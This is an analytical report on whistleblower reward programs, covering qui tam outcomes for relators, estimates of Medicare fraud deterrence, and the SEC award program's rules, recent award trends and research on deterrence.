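More than a third of the employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample hid their identities. Of the 17 who didn't, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, pushed them into resigning or greatly changed their duties. George Galatis, an engineer who reported problems at Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again. Awards from successful qui tam suits averaged $46.7 million, but there were only three, and the researchers list two of them under the same man, Donald McLendon.

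Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample, identifying about 1,600 employee relators from court records. They read what 897 of them, all of whom had first complained internally, said about their employers' reactions. The company ignored the complaint in 60 percent of cases and opened an investigation in only 6 percent. Companies fired 37 percent of the employees and harassed 16 percent. Another 7 percent resigned, and about a fifth reported no retaliation. Relators who were also seeking compensation for retaliation had an incentive to describe it fully, so the retaliation figures may be somewhat high.

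The relators fared better afterward than earlier accounts had suggested. The researchers found profiles for 89 of them on a professional networking site. These relators spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was better than the old one for 31 percent, about equal for 21 percent and worse for 10 percent, while another 21 percent became self-employed. More than a third moved to a different industry. An average of eight years after filing, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the one they had held at the company they accused. Senior executives seem to have done worse, but the sample included only six. People whose careers have collapsed are probably less likely to keep up a profile, which would make these results too favorable.

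The profiles also show only what people choose to report, so the researchers searched public records as well. They matched 86 of the 89 relators with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company, and compared the two groups over the following ten years. This comparison may also miss the relators whose careers suffered most, because everyone in it had a profile too. The relators' income fell by 7.3 to 8.6 percent relative to their colleagues', or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were also more likely to face court judgments or claims on their property, mainly in the first year. The researchers found no increase in bankruptcy, divorce or trouble with the law. They had no medical records, so they couldn't measure depression or anxiety.

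However, the researchers estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighborhood, not from their pay. A relator who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss. The method detects only losses serious enough to make people move somewhere poorer, so the true fall in income could easily be larger.

Against this loss, Dey and colleagues set an expected award of about $140,000:

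0.185 × $3.8 million × 0.20 ≈ $140,000

The expected award is calculated from the proportion of suits that settle, the average settlement and the relator's typical share. A relator losing $6,500 a year in income would take more than 20 years to lose that much, and the researchers conclude that awards compensate relators for what they lose. This is true only on average, because on these figures four relators in five receive nothing and bear the whole loss themselves. The fifth receives about $760,000, on average four years after filing, and pays part of it to her lawyer.

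The average also depends heavily on a few huge cases. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, analyzed 3,269 completed health care suits and found that the average settlement was $22.7 million but the median only $1.5 million. The median award was $250,000 per case. Relators recovered money for the government in 35.7 percent of the suits, so most people who sue get nothing. Some relators drop a sound case because it costs too much to pursue, so the other suits weren't all baseless.

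### Medicare spending after a suit

If suits deter fraud, the government should pay out less money, including to companies that nobody sued. Leder-Luis tried to measure this for Medicare, using billing records from 1999 to 2016 to examine total spending on the types of care that whistleblowers had called fraudulent. That total includes fraud nobody detected, so he didn't have to count hidden cases.

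It is hard to know what Medicare would have spent without the suits. Leder-Luis estimated this with a synthetic control, a blend of other kinds of spending whose total had grown like spending on the treatment in question before the suits. Spending on a fraudulent treatment often grows unusually fast, which makes a match hard to find, so he also allowed comparisons with spending that had surged in earlier or later years. To estimate what the suits saved, he took the gap between the blend and actual spending over the five years after the first suit, subtracted any increase in spending on obvious substitutes, and gave less weight to later years.

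He applied this to four groups of suits, each with more than $100 million in settlements.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating extra payments for costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Needless hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
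| Other needless hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The headline result is that suits which recovered $1.9 billion deterred another $18.9 billion of spending, about ten dollars for each dollar recovered. But 92 percent of the savings come from the first row of the table. Medicare usually pays a hospital a fixed amount for each diagnosis and adds an "outlier payment" if a patient is exceptionally expensive to treat. Hospitals could collect more of these payments by manipulating the costs they reported. In November 2002 a suit accused the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare of doing so, and Tenet later settled for $788 million without admitting guilt. Outlier payments to all hospitals fell by more than half, from about $500 million a month.

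The suit may not have caused all of that fall. Leder-Luis writes that the formula hospitals exploited applied before 2004, which implies that Medicare changed it a little over a year after the suit. A new formula would have cut the payments even if no hospital feared relators. The suit may well have prompted the change and so be partly responsible for the savings, but savings from closing a loophole are weak evidence of deterrence. Without this case, the estimated savings drop to about $1.46 billion against settlements of $987 million, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

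The estimate also depends on how fast the payments would otherwise have grown. Assuming that spending in all four cases would have stayed at its level before the suits gives savings of $5.56 billion, and assuming that it would have continued along its earlier trend gives $13.7 billion. A version of the main method that removes shocks common to all Medicare spending gives $27.6 billion.

The other three cases differ a good deal. Hospitals had been keeping spine patients overnight because Medicare paid $6,000 to $11,000 for a stay and only $500 to $2,000 for the same procedure without one. After the suits, Medicare spent $539 million less on short hospital stays of this kind but $258 million more on outpatient spine procedures, which offset about half of the saving. Spending on Botox rose slightly faster than the comparison. The Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraines about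 two months after the manufacturer settled, so the use that relators had objected to became legal. Of the $600 million in that settlement, $375 million was a criminal fine.

These were also some of the largest successful suits ever brought, and they represent only about 7 percent of the money from health care settlements. A typical suit probably deters much less fraud. Leder-Luis also measured the effects of successful suits in a system that already had qui tam awards. Estimating the effect of the awards themselves would also require knowing how many of these frauds the government would have found anyway, and how soon.

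Even so, the suits appear to have saved the government far more than it spent on them. Leder-Luis estimates that it spent at most $108.5 million on health care qui tam suits in 2018. The savings from the three smaller cases alone would cover 13 years of spending at that level, not counting the money recovered. His figure leaves out what defendants and relators spent on lawyers, for which he had no good data. In a separate analysis of the spine procedure, he found no evidence that the suits had harmed patients.

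Leder-Luis also criticizes the act for paying relators a share of what the government has already lost but nothing for the losses they prevent. A relator may therefore not find it worthwhile to sue over a fraud that has just begun, even though stopping it early might save the most. He suggests that the government could also pay relators for part of the later savings, but his own estimates vary so much with the method that it would be hard to agree on the amount.

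### State laws and company accounts

The federal False Claims Act doesn't normally cover accounting fraud, because a company that deceives its shareholders takes no money from the federal government. Such fraud can cost states money, however, because their pension funds own shares. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough that an employee might win an award for exposing accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Another 11 states had laws that covered only Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and 22 had none.

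Heemin Lee, an accounting researcher, used state false claims laws to measure deterrence. A company anywhere in the country became exposed to such a law when a state that owned its shares passed one, or when a state that already had one bought its shares. Lee could therefore compare companies before and after exposure, and with others that weren't exposed at the time. To avoid relying on detected frauds, she used statistical models that estimate the probability of fraud from warning signs in a company's published accounts, such as inflated sales and overstated inventory. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* reports that exposure to a state law reduced this probability by 7 percent. Audit fees fell by 5 percent, perhaps because auditors saw less risk of being held liable for a client's fraud.

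Berger and Lee returned to the question in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), a paper mainly about the SEC's award program. They estimated the probability of fraud using the F-score, which combines signs of poor-quality earnings with data on a company's performance and its need for outside money. After companies became exposed to a broad state law, that probability fell by 11.5 percent of its starting level, which was already low. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that about 112 in every 1,000 large public companies are committing fraud at any time. If the F-score tracks real fraud, exposure to a state law would reduce that number to about 99.

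The F-score only measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, and researchers developed it from misstatements that had come to light, so it may miss the kinds of fraud that nobody catches. Scores could also fall because managers who feared informants hid their fraud better, rather than committing less of it. State pension funds don't pick shares at random, either. A fund that avoids risky companies, or presses the ones it owns to improve their accounting, could produce the same pattern even if the whistleblower law had no effect. It is also unclear how many managers knew that a pension fund's holding exposed them to a suit in another state.

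Berger and Lee also found that the state laws had a larger effect where they offered whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. This makes the pension funds' own choices a less likely explanation, because a fund's caution about risky companies has no obvious connection with the size of the awards in its state. This result is the best evidence in their study that the money itself deters fraud.

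## The SEC program: how a tip becomes an award

An employee who knows that her company is deceiving its shareholders usually has to report it to the SEC, because she can't sue under the False Claims Act. Before 2010 she had little reason to expect money for reporting it, because the SEC could pay bounties only for tips about insider trading, which is trading shares using confidential information. Congress had created the bounty in 1988, capped it at 10 percent of the civil penalty and left the SEC free to pay nothing. By early 2010 the SEC had paid five people a total of $159,537, according to its inspector general.

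Harry Markopolos could not have earned this bounty for his warnings about Madoff, because Madoff's fraud did not involve insider trading. Madoff's arrest in December 2008 embarrassed the SEC and strengthened the case for a better program. Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, extended awards to every kind of securities violation and required the SEC to pay every informant who qualifies.

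The SEC adopted the detailed rules in 2011 by a vote of three to two. Many companies had wanted it to require employees to report internally before they could claim an award. The SEC refused, but gave employees some incentives to report internally anyway.

### From tip to investigation

Suppose an accountant at a listed company discovers that her employer has been recording sales that never took place. She can report this on the SEC's tip form under her own name or anonymously. To stay anonymous, she must hire a lawyer, who checks her identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and submits the tip for her. Even if she gives her name, Dodd-Frank bars the SEC from disclosing anything likely to identify her, with some exceptions.

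The SEC warns in its rules that an informant who misses a required step or deadline may lose her award. If she emailed an investigator she knows instead of filing the form, she has 30 days to correct the mistake from learning of the requirements or hiring a lawyer, whichever comes first (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The SEC must also be able to show easily and unambiguously that she otherwise qualifies.

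Her tip goes to the Office of Market Intelligence, which sorts everything that reaches the enforcement division. The SEC (2024) told Senator Grassley in a letter that the office had 22 attorneys, three accountants and three market surveillance specialists, plus managers and support staff. It processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2023. If those 28 people had shared the work equally, each would have handled about six every working day.

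Some of these tips are noise. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two people sent more than 14,000 the year before.

If the tip looks promising, enforcement staff may open an investigation, which can last five years. The accountant has no control over it, but she can explain transactions, name witnesses and point to documents, which can raise her award. Her tip doesn't have to start the investigation to earn an award. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), 27 of that year's 47 successful whistleblowers caused the agency to open an investigation or examination, while 20 contributed significantly to one already under way.

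### From penalty to payment

A whistleblower can claim an award only if the SEC brings a covered action, which is an enforcement action with sanctions over $1 million. The agency posts a notice of each one on its website, and she then has 90 days to apply. Staff in the Office of the Whistleblower ask the investigators whether anybody might qualify, but she is responsible for applying on time and may have to watch the website for years. If she reported anonymously, she must also reveal her identity to the SEC on the claim form, according to the rule as reproduced on the legal site LegalFix.

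The claim then goes through several stages:

1. Attorneys in the Office of the Whistleblower take statements from the investigators about what she contributed, and recommend an award or a denial.
2. A small group known as the Claims Review Staff, chosen by the director of enforcement, issues a preliminary determination, which includes the proposed percentage if it favors an award.
3. She can ask the group to reconsider. If she doesn't contest a denial, it becomes final automatically.
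4. Otherwise the group sends a proposed final determination to the SEC's commissioners. If none of them asks for a review within 30 days, it becomes the final order.

A whistleblower can appeal a denial to a federal appeals court within 30 days, but can't appeal the amount of an award if it is between 10 and 30 percent.

The SEC has a shorter procedure for plainly weak claims, in which the Office of the Whistleblower issues the preliminary denial itself. The office used it 198 times in fiscal year 2025. The SEC can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year.

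Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports that an inspector general found informants waited more than a year on average for a final decision after their information had led to a penalty. Before late 2019, the average was nearly four years.

The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up and violators finance through the sanctions they pay. It doesn't take awards out of money due to victims. The fund paid whistleblowers $170 million in fiscal year 2025 and held about $319 million at the end of the year. The SEC granted only $60 million in new awards that year, and much of the $170 million went to awards granted in earlier years.

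Awards come years after tips, so comparing the two within a single year is misleading. The SEC received about 24,500 tips in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and granted awards to 113 people in 2025 and 2026. If a typical case takes four years, roughly one tip in 220 led to an award. An insider with documents should have much better odds, because so many tips contain nothing useful. But she would need to be more than 20 times as likely to succeed as the average informant to have even a 10 percent chance.

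### Who can't claim

Outsiders such as investors, competitors and market analysts can also receive awards, and they made up about 38 percent of recipients in 2024. Every informant must provide original information, meaning information from their own knowledge or analysis that the SEC did not already have. An analyst who works only from published accounts can qualify if her analysis reveals something that isn't generally known, so someone like Markopolos could be paid today.

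The rules exclude several groups, mostly people who already have a duty to deal with the violation or who might abuse their position:

- employees of financial regulators, the Justice Department, the police and foreign governments
- close relatives of SEC employees, and people who live with them
- anyone convicted of a crime connected with the case
- lawyers who would be betraying a client's confidence, unless professional rules allow the disclosure
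- directors and executives who heard of the violation from somebody else or through the company's procedures for reporting misconduct
- compliance officers, internal auditors and outside accountants who came across it in their work
- anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC.

Despite the bars, executives and compliance staff can claim an award if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim once 120 days have passed since they told the people responsible for dealing with the violation, or since they learned of it in circumstances suggesting that those people already knew. The delay gives the company time to act, and the prospect of an award to an insider encourages it to do so.

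The accountant must also provide the information voluntarily. If the SEC or certain other authorities have already asked her about the subject, she gets no award for her answers. Her tip must also have contributed to the case, so the SEC denies claims where the enforcement staff never received or used the information.

This last requirement means that an informant who does everything required of her can still lose her award through the agency's inattention. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* describes an order of February 26, 2026, denying an award because officials had not read the tip. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, but the order follows from the rule, since an award is a payment for help and an unread tip hasn't helped anybody.

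The Commission is sometimes more lenient. Financial Advisor's *Tips and Claims* reports that it once overruled its staff and awarded about $14 million to a person who the SEC's lawyers believed did not meet the law's definition of a whistleblower. The magazine also found that the agency had rejected some claims for breaking program rules while approving others in similar circumstances, so even an insider who reads the rules closely can't be sure how they will apply to her.

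### How the SEC sets the percentage

Suppose the accountant's tip leads to an order for $15 million, of which the SEC collects $12 million. Her award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, or $1.2 million to $3.6 million. Since 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant should receive the full 30 percent if the largest possible award is $5 million or less. Under that presumption, she would receive $3.6 million.

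The SEC can depart from the presumption if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if such a large award would be against the public interest, but it rarely does. In fiscal year 2024, it applied the presumption in about 90 percent of the cases small enough to qualify.

The presumption doesn't apply if she delayed unreasonably, took part in the violation or interfered with her employer's procedures for reporting misconduct. The SEC then weighs those faults against the importance of her information, the help she gave and the value of the case to law enforcement. If it set her award at 20 percent because she waited too long, she would receive $2.4 million, which is $1.2 million less than she would have received under the presumption.

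The penalty for delay partly addresses Depoorter and De Mot's worry about informants who wait for a fraud to grow. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025 and three the year before. Over the two years, it reduced seven because the informant had participated in the misconduct or profited from it, and none because the informant had interfered with internal procedures.

When the SEC calculates an award for a whistleblower who took part in the misconduct, it also leaves out any sanctions she has to pay herself and any the company has to pay mainly because of conduct she directed, planned or initiated. The manager who ordered the false sales would therefore gain little by reporting them.

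Complaining internally can raise the award. If the accountant tells her employer first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal complaint, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime doesn't get ahead of her. She can also get credit for what the company finds. In July 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal complaints had led an employer to investigate and report itself.

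If several informants qualify, they share a single award of 10 to 30 percent. In August 2024 two people shared about $98 million. The one whose tip started the investigations got about $82 million, and the other, who came later and helped with one part of the case, got about $16 million.

The presumption disappears once collected sanctions exceed about $16.7 million, the point at which a 30 percent award reaches the $5 million limit. Oddly, the accountant could in principle receive as little as $1.7 million if sanctions were just above that level. The SEC may not reduce her percentage merely because the award would be large in dollars, but she is no longer nearly certain to receive 30 percent.

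A case qualifies for an award only if the SEC orders more than $1 million in sanctions, and the size of the award depends on how much the SEC collects. A whistleblower therefore gets nothing from a $900,000 order that the company pays in full, or from a $15 million order if the company has no money left. On September 30, 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a good deal of time. The whistleblower received no money because the SEC had collected nothing from the violator.

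### Protection from the employer

Dodd-Frank also lets an employee sue directly in federal court if her employer punishes her for reporting. She can seek her old job, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs, and she usually has six years to sue. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can't recover twice her lost pay.

In 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed the Dodd-Frank remedy in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. The SEC's 2011 rules had extended the Dodd-Frank remedy to employees who complained only internally. The justices unanimously rejected that reading because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives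 information to the SEC.

The decision is hard to reconcile with the rules on awards. The SEC pays more to people who complain internally, but an employee who does that first has no protection under Dodd-Frank until she also reports to the SEC. If her boss fires her before then, she has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. A careful lawyer would therefore tell her to send the SEC a written tip before she talks to her boss, or at least on the same day. She would still get credit for reporting internally, but the company would have little time to fix the problem before the government learned of it.

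Some employers try to prevent reports altogether through contracts. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the contract actually silenced anybody. In its largest case of this kind, J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million penalty in 2024 over settlements with hundreds of clients. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency themselves. (In the same year whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment contracts under this rule.)

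An employee can't sue under the rule herself, so it depends on the SEC's willingness to enforce it. The agency brought five cases under the rule in fiscal year 2023 and 11 in 2024. Its 2025 results included none, according to *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The SEC has punished retaliation much less often, in only five cases between 2011 and September 2024. An employee whose employer retaliates will therefore probably have to bring her own suit.

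### Why awards fell and partly recovered

| Fiscal year | Awards | People | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

The 2026 award figures come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). They match the summary of the SEC's November 16, 2026 annual whistleblower report in Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). In September 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and has its own award program, announced 15 awards that also came to just over $158 million (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026). That money is separate from the SEC's total.

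The total amount the SEC awarded to whistleblowers fell by three-quarters between 2024 and 2025 because the average per recipient dropped from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. The number of recipients rose by one.

A few very large cases explain much of the change in annual totals. The SEC lists a $279 million award in May 2023 and $104 million from another case that August, which together made up almost two-thirds of that year's record total. Three cases, with awards of about $98 million, $37 million and $28 million, made up a similar share in 2024. No 2025 award is on the SEC's list of its ten largest, the smallest of which is $37 million. Cases that large are so rare that a year without one could easily be due to chance.

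There is also evidence that the SEC has become stricter in reviewing claims. The newsletter Securities Docket describes a Bloomberg Law count which found that the Commission, by then with a Republican majority, denied awards in 31 consecutive orders between April 21 and July 15, 2025, the longest such run in the program's history. The SEC granted three awards the day after the run ended, two days after Bloomberg Law had asked about the lack of approvals. By then, the agency had approved about 13 percent of claims in 2025, compared with about 37 percent through July 2024.

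The SEC's own figures show a similar fall over a longer period. Awards made up 41 percent of final decisions in fiscal year 2022, 32 percent in 2023 and about 29 percent in 2024. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, an approval rate of 15 percent. The lower rate doesn't prove that good claims are failing. The agency may have been clearing out hopeless claims, as its heavy use of the short procedure for weak claims suggests. The number of successful claimants held steady, which fits that explanation better than a general crackdown.

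The SEC could still be paying lower percentages, as Smoak suspects when she calls it more stingy. Outsiders can't check, because the SEC normally removes the percentage and the name of the case from its published orders to protect the whistleblower. These redactions also make it hard for an insider to judge what her information is worth.

Staff cuts are a weaker explanation for the slowdown than they seem, because the SEC decided the claims of 323 people in 2025, about twice the 163 final orders it issued in 2024. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, connects the slowdown with a backlog and a 17 percent fall in the agency's headcount. The cuts may have held back large awards, which take more work than rejecting a claim with no connection to the case.

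The recovery in 2026 came late and suddenly. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August 10 it had awarded $88 million to 25 people, as Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. (The title seems to conflict with these figures, which give an average of $3.5 million, nearly three times the 2025 average.) The SEC awarded another $70 million to 40 people in the last seven weeks of the fiscal year.

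Much of this money probably went to claims that the Claims Review Staff had already backed in fiscal year 2025, when it issued 82 preliminary determinations in favor of awards, far more than became final. Sean McKessy, the first head of the Office of the Whistleblower and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, cited them as a reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). If the 2026 awards came largely from that backlog, the award totals overstate the program's improvement from 2025 to 2026.

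The drop in enforcement actions has probably had little effect on awards so far. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen of the law firm Sidley Austin note that the SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal year 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years. The number fell again in 2026, while awards more than doubled. Most of the awards in both years must have come from cases the SEC had finished earlier, when it was bringing more of them.

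That will change as the recent cases reach the award stage. In fiscal year 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.1 billion, compared with $8.2 billion in 2024. If violators paid in full and an informant had helped with every case, awards at 10 to 30 percent would total between $110 million and $330 million. The actual total will be lower because violators won't pay in full and many cases have no informant. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, wants a more active division, according to WilmerHale, and new cases could make up the difference. Without them, awards are likely to shrink again within a few years, even if the SEC treats each claim generously.

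## What the SEC program has changed

By the SEC's count, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and September 2024. An award can't exceed 30 percent of the money collected, so violators in those cases must have paid at least $7.3 billion. These figures show how active the program has been, but its effect is harder to measure because it depends on how many violations the SEC would have missed, or companies would have committed, without awards.

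Tips differ a good deal in how much they change the outcome. One informant learned of an SEC action against a company, found similar conduct elsewhere and received $1.5 million for reporting it. The SEC might never have found that violation by itself. Another informant pointed out an additional issue in an investigation that was already open, which increased a penalty the violator would probably have faced anyway. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded about $2 million to someone whose tip helped stop an ongoing fraud. Totals of sanctions don't include whatever investors saved as a result.

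Even when a tip prompts a new investigation, a journalist or an auditor might have exposed the violation later, or the informant might have reported it without the prospect of an award.

### Penalties with and without a whistleblower

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) compared 145 cases in which an employee had blown the whistle with 988 in which nobody had, all brought by the SEC or the Justice Department between 1978 and 2012. Bigger frauds may attract both more whistleblowers and bigger penalties, so the study adjusted for the share price reaction to the news, the length of the violation, the number of top executives named in the case and several other signs of severity.

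After these adjustments, companies paid an average of $77 million more when there was a whistleblower, and their employees paid $39 million more. Prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer. Over the 145 cases, the extra penalties come to about $16.9 billion, roughly a fifth of all penalties in the period.

In the 2015 version of the study, cases with whistleblowers also took about 10 months longer from start to finish. However, the published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018), found that regulators began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower. It covers only cases since 2002, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both could be true. An early tip may get an investigation started and then give staff more to look into. Whistleblowers also may not have caused all of the extra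 10 months. The 2015 version counted any complaint made between the start of the violation and the end of the proceedings, and a longer case gives employees more time to complain.

There is a similar doubt about the penalties. Employees may be more willing to come forward when a fraud is especially blatant, and share prices and executive job titles don't fully measure how blatant it is. Call and colleagues tried a second method, which reweights the cases to make the two groups more alike. They attributed an even larger share of the penalties to whistleblowers this way, 27.5 percent, but this method too can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded.

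Most of these whistleblowers came forward before the SEC offered awards for reporting accounting fraud. The 2018 study drew partly on 934 allegations that employees made in complaints to the Labor Department between 2002 and 2010. So the research is fairly good evidence that employees' information strengthens cases, but it can't show whether paying for information brings in more of it. Call and colleagues write that they did not set out to test any particular program.

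### Company accounts after 2011

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu looked for signs of deterrence in accruals, the amounts a company records before any cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't yet paid for. Accruals depend on judgment, which makes it easy to exaggerate profits with them. The researchers estimated a normal level of accruals for each company from its cash flows, changes in its revenue, and its property and equipment, and treated the rest as abnormal.

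*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports early results from a large sample of US companies from 2006 to 2014. Abnormal accruals fell by about 11 percent after the SEC program began, and a statistical estimate of the probability of fraud also fell. The published version, *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023), also reports a significant fall in the likelihood of fraud.

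But the years before the program include the financial crisis, when many companies wrote off huge sums. The accruals measure counts both unusually large expenses and unusually large income as abnormal, so it might have fallen as the economy recovered even without the program. Wiedman and Zhu therefore made further comparisons.

They first looked at health care companies, whose employees could already bring qui tam suits, and found no significant fall in abnormal accruals. This fits the theory, but a real change in a small group of companies can easily fail to reach statistical significance. They also found that aggressive reporting fell more at US companies than at Canadian ones. That helps rule out a worldwide recovery as the explanation, but not the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, which changed many other rules for US companies at about the same time.

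In a sample of 224 companies with ratings for the quality of their internal reporting programs, those with poor programs improved the most. An employee who doesn't trust the company hotline is more likely to go to the SEC, so awards posed the greatest threat to these companies. They may also have had the most room to improve.

Berger and Lee used a better comparison group within the United States, made up of companies that state false claims laws already covered because pension funds had invested in them. Other companies faced the threat of paid informants for the first time when the SEC program began. The rest of Dodd-Frank applied to both groups, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. Radical Compliance's *Study* reports that the probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 112 in every 1,000 large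 companies are committing fraud at any time. If that is right, a fall of that size would mean 13 to 25 fewer.

This comparison could understate the effect, because the SEC program also covered the companies that already faced state laws. If SEC awards deterred fraud in both groups, the difference between them captures only part of the change. The comparison could also overstate the effect. Pension funds tend to own large companies, so the newly exposed companies were probably smaller and may have had other reasons to change.

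The timing is also a little odd, because Wiedman and Zhu's data end before the SEC had paid many informants. Only 34 people had received awards by the time of the SEC's 2016 report, according to Call and colleagues. If the program caused the improvement in accounts, managers must have been reacting mainly to the prospect of awards. That is plausible, since company lawyers had followed the new rules closely. But the deterrent could weaken if employees come to believe that the SEC rejects most claims, and data from 2014 can't show whether that has happened.

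### Executives who trade their own shares

Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, studied the profits that executives, directors and other insiders make by trading shares in their own companies. He divided companies by how much the SEC program had changed the likelihood of whistleblowing. After the program began, insiders' profits on share purchases fell at the more affected companies relative to the less affected ones. Insiders also made fewer sales before events that investors saw as bad news.

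Executives have to disclose their trades whether or not anyone suspects them, so this method can pick up wrongdoing that nobody has detected. It also measures actual profits, which are more concrete than a warning sign in a company's accounts. But a well-timed purchase isn't necessarily illegal, and some of the fall may come from nervous executives giving up lawful trades.

The SEC could already pay for tips about insider trading before 2010. So if the new program caused the change in trading, the likely reasons are that awards became larger and more certain, employees gained better protection, or more people had heard of the program.

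### The two people behind the flood of tips

Supporters of the program can most easily point to the number of tips, but tips from two people have badly distorted it. The table excludes those tips, using figures from the SEC's annual reports.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
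| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total number of tips rose by 36 percent in 2024 and by another 8 percent in 2025. Excluding the two people's tips, the number fell slightly in 2024 and then rose by more than a third in 2025. So the growth among other informants came in 2025, when the SEC granted far less money than usual. The low awards had evidently not discouraged people by then, though many informants may not have known about them.

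Tips from the two people distort other statistics as well. The SEC lists South Carolina first among the states that sent the most tips in 2024, ahead of Florida, California, Texas and New York, and one of the two may well live there. In 2025 about 11 percent of all tips concerned company disclosures and accounts. If none of those came from the two people, the share among everyone else's tips was about 20 percent.

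The SEC's ban on people who repeatedly make frivolous claims and its shorter procedure for weak claims do little about this problem, because both apply to award applications, which come after a case has ended. The SEC received only 396 applications in 2024. Neither rule affects someone who sends thousands of tips and never applies for an award.

Staff still have to look at the tips. At five minutes each, 12,000 tips would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The actual time is probably shorter because staff soon learn to recognize repeat senders. The same number of plausible tips, each from a different person, would be a much bigger problem.

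### Why the cost of a lawsuit deters weak claims

In Casey and Niblett's model, weak claims are screened out by the part of a lawsuit's cost that the relator bears only if she loses. A relator who wins gets her legal fees back, so the risk of paying them matters far less to someone with proof than to someone with a rumor.

Their earlier example has a $20 million penalty and a $250,000 cost of reporting. At a 25 percent award, an insider who reports a rumor as a tip, with a 10 percent chance of success, would receive $500,000 on average, leaving her $250,000 ahead. If she had to sue instead, losing would cost her another $300,000 in legal fees. With a 90 percent chance of losing, she would pay $270,000 in fees on average, which would leave her $20,000 behind, so she would stay quiet. An insider with proof is certain to win, so she would still gain $4.75 million.

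Raising the award to 30 percent undoes this. Reporting the rumor now brings in $600,000 on average, which leaves the insider $80,000 ahead after legal fees. Casey and Niblett therefore conclude that lower awards and higher costs for informants can often improve enforcement.

The cost of suing also deters some good claims. Suppose an insider has an even chance of proving a smaller fraud with a penalty of $3 million. At an award rate of 25 percent, her expected award is $375,000. On average, she would gain $125,000 by submitting a free tip but lose $25,000 by suing. The government would miss a case with far better prospects than most of the tips it receives. It is hard to say how often this happens, because nobody can count the claims that people never file.

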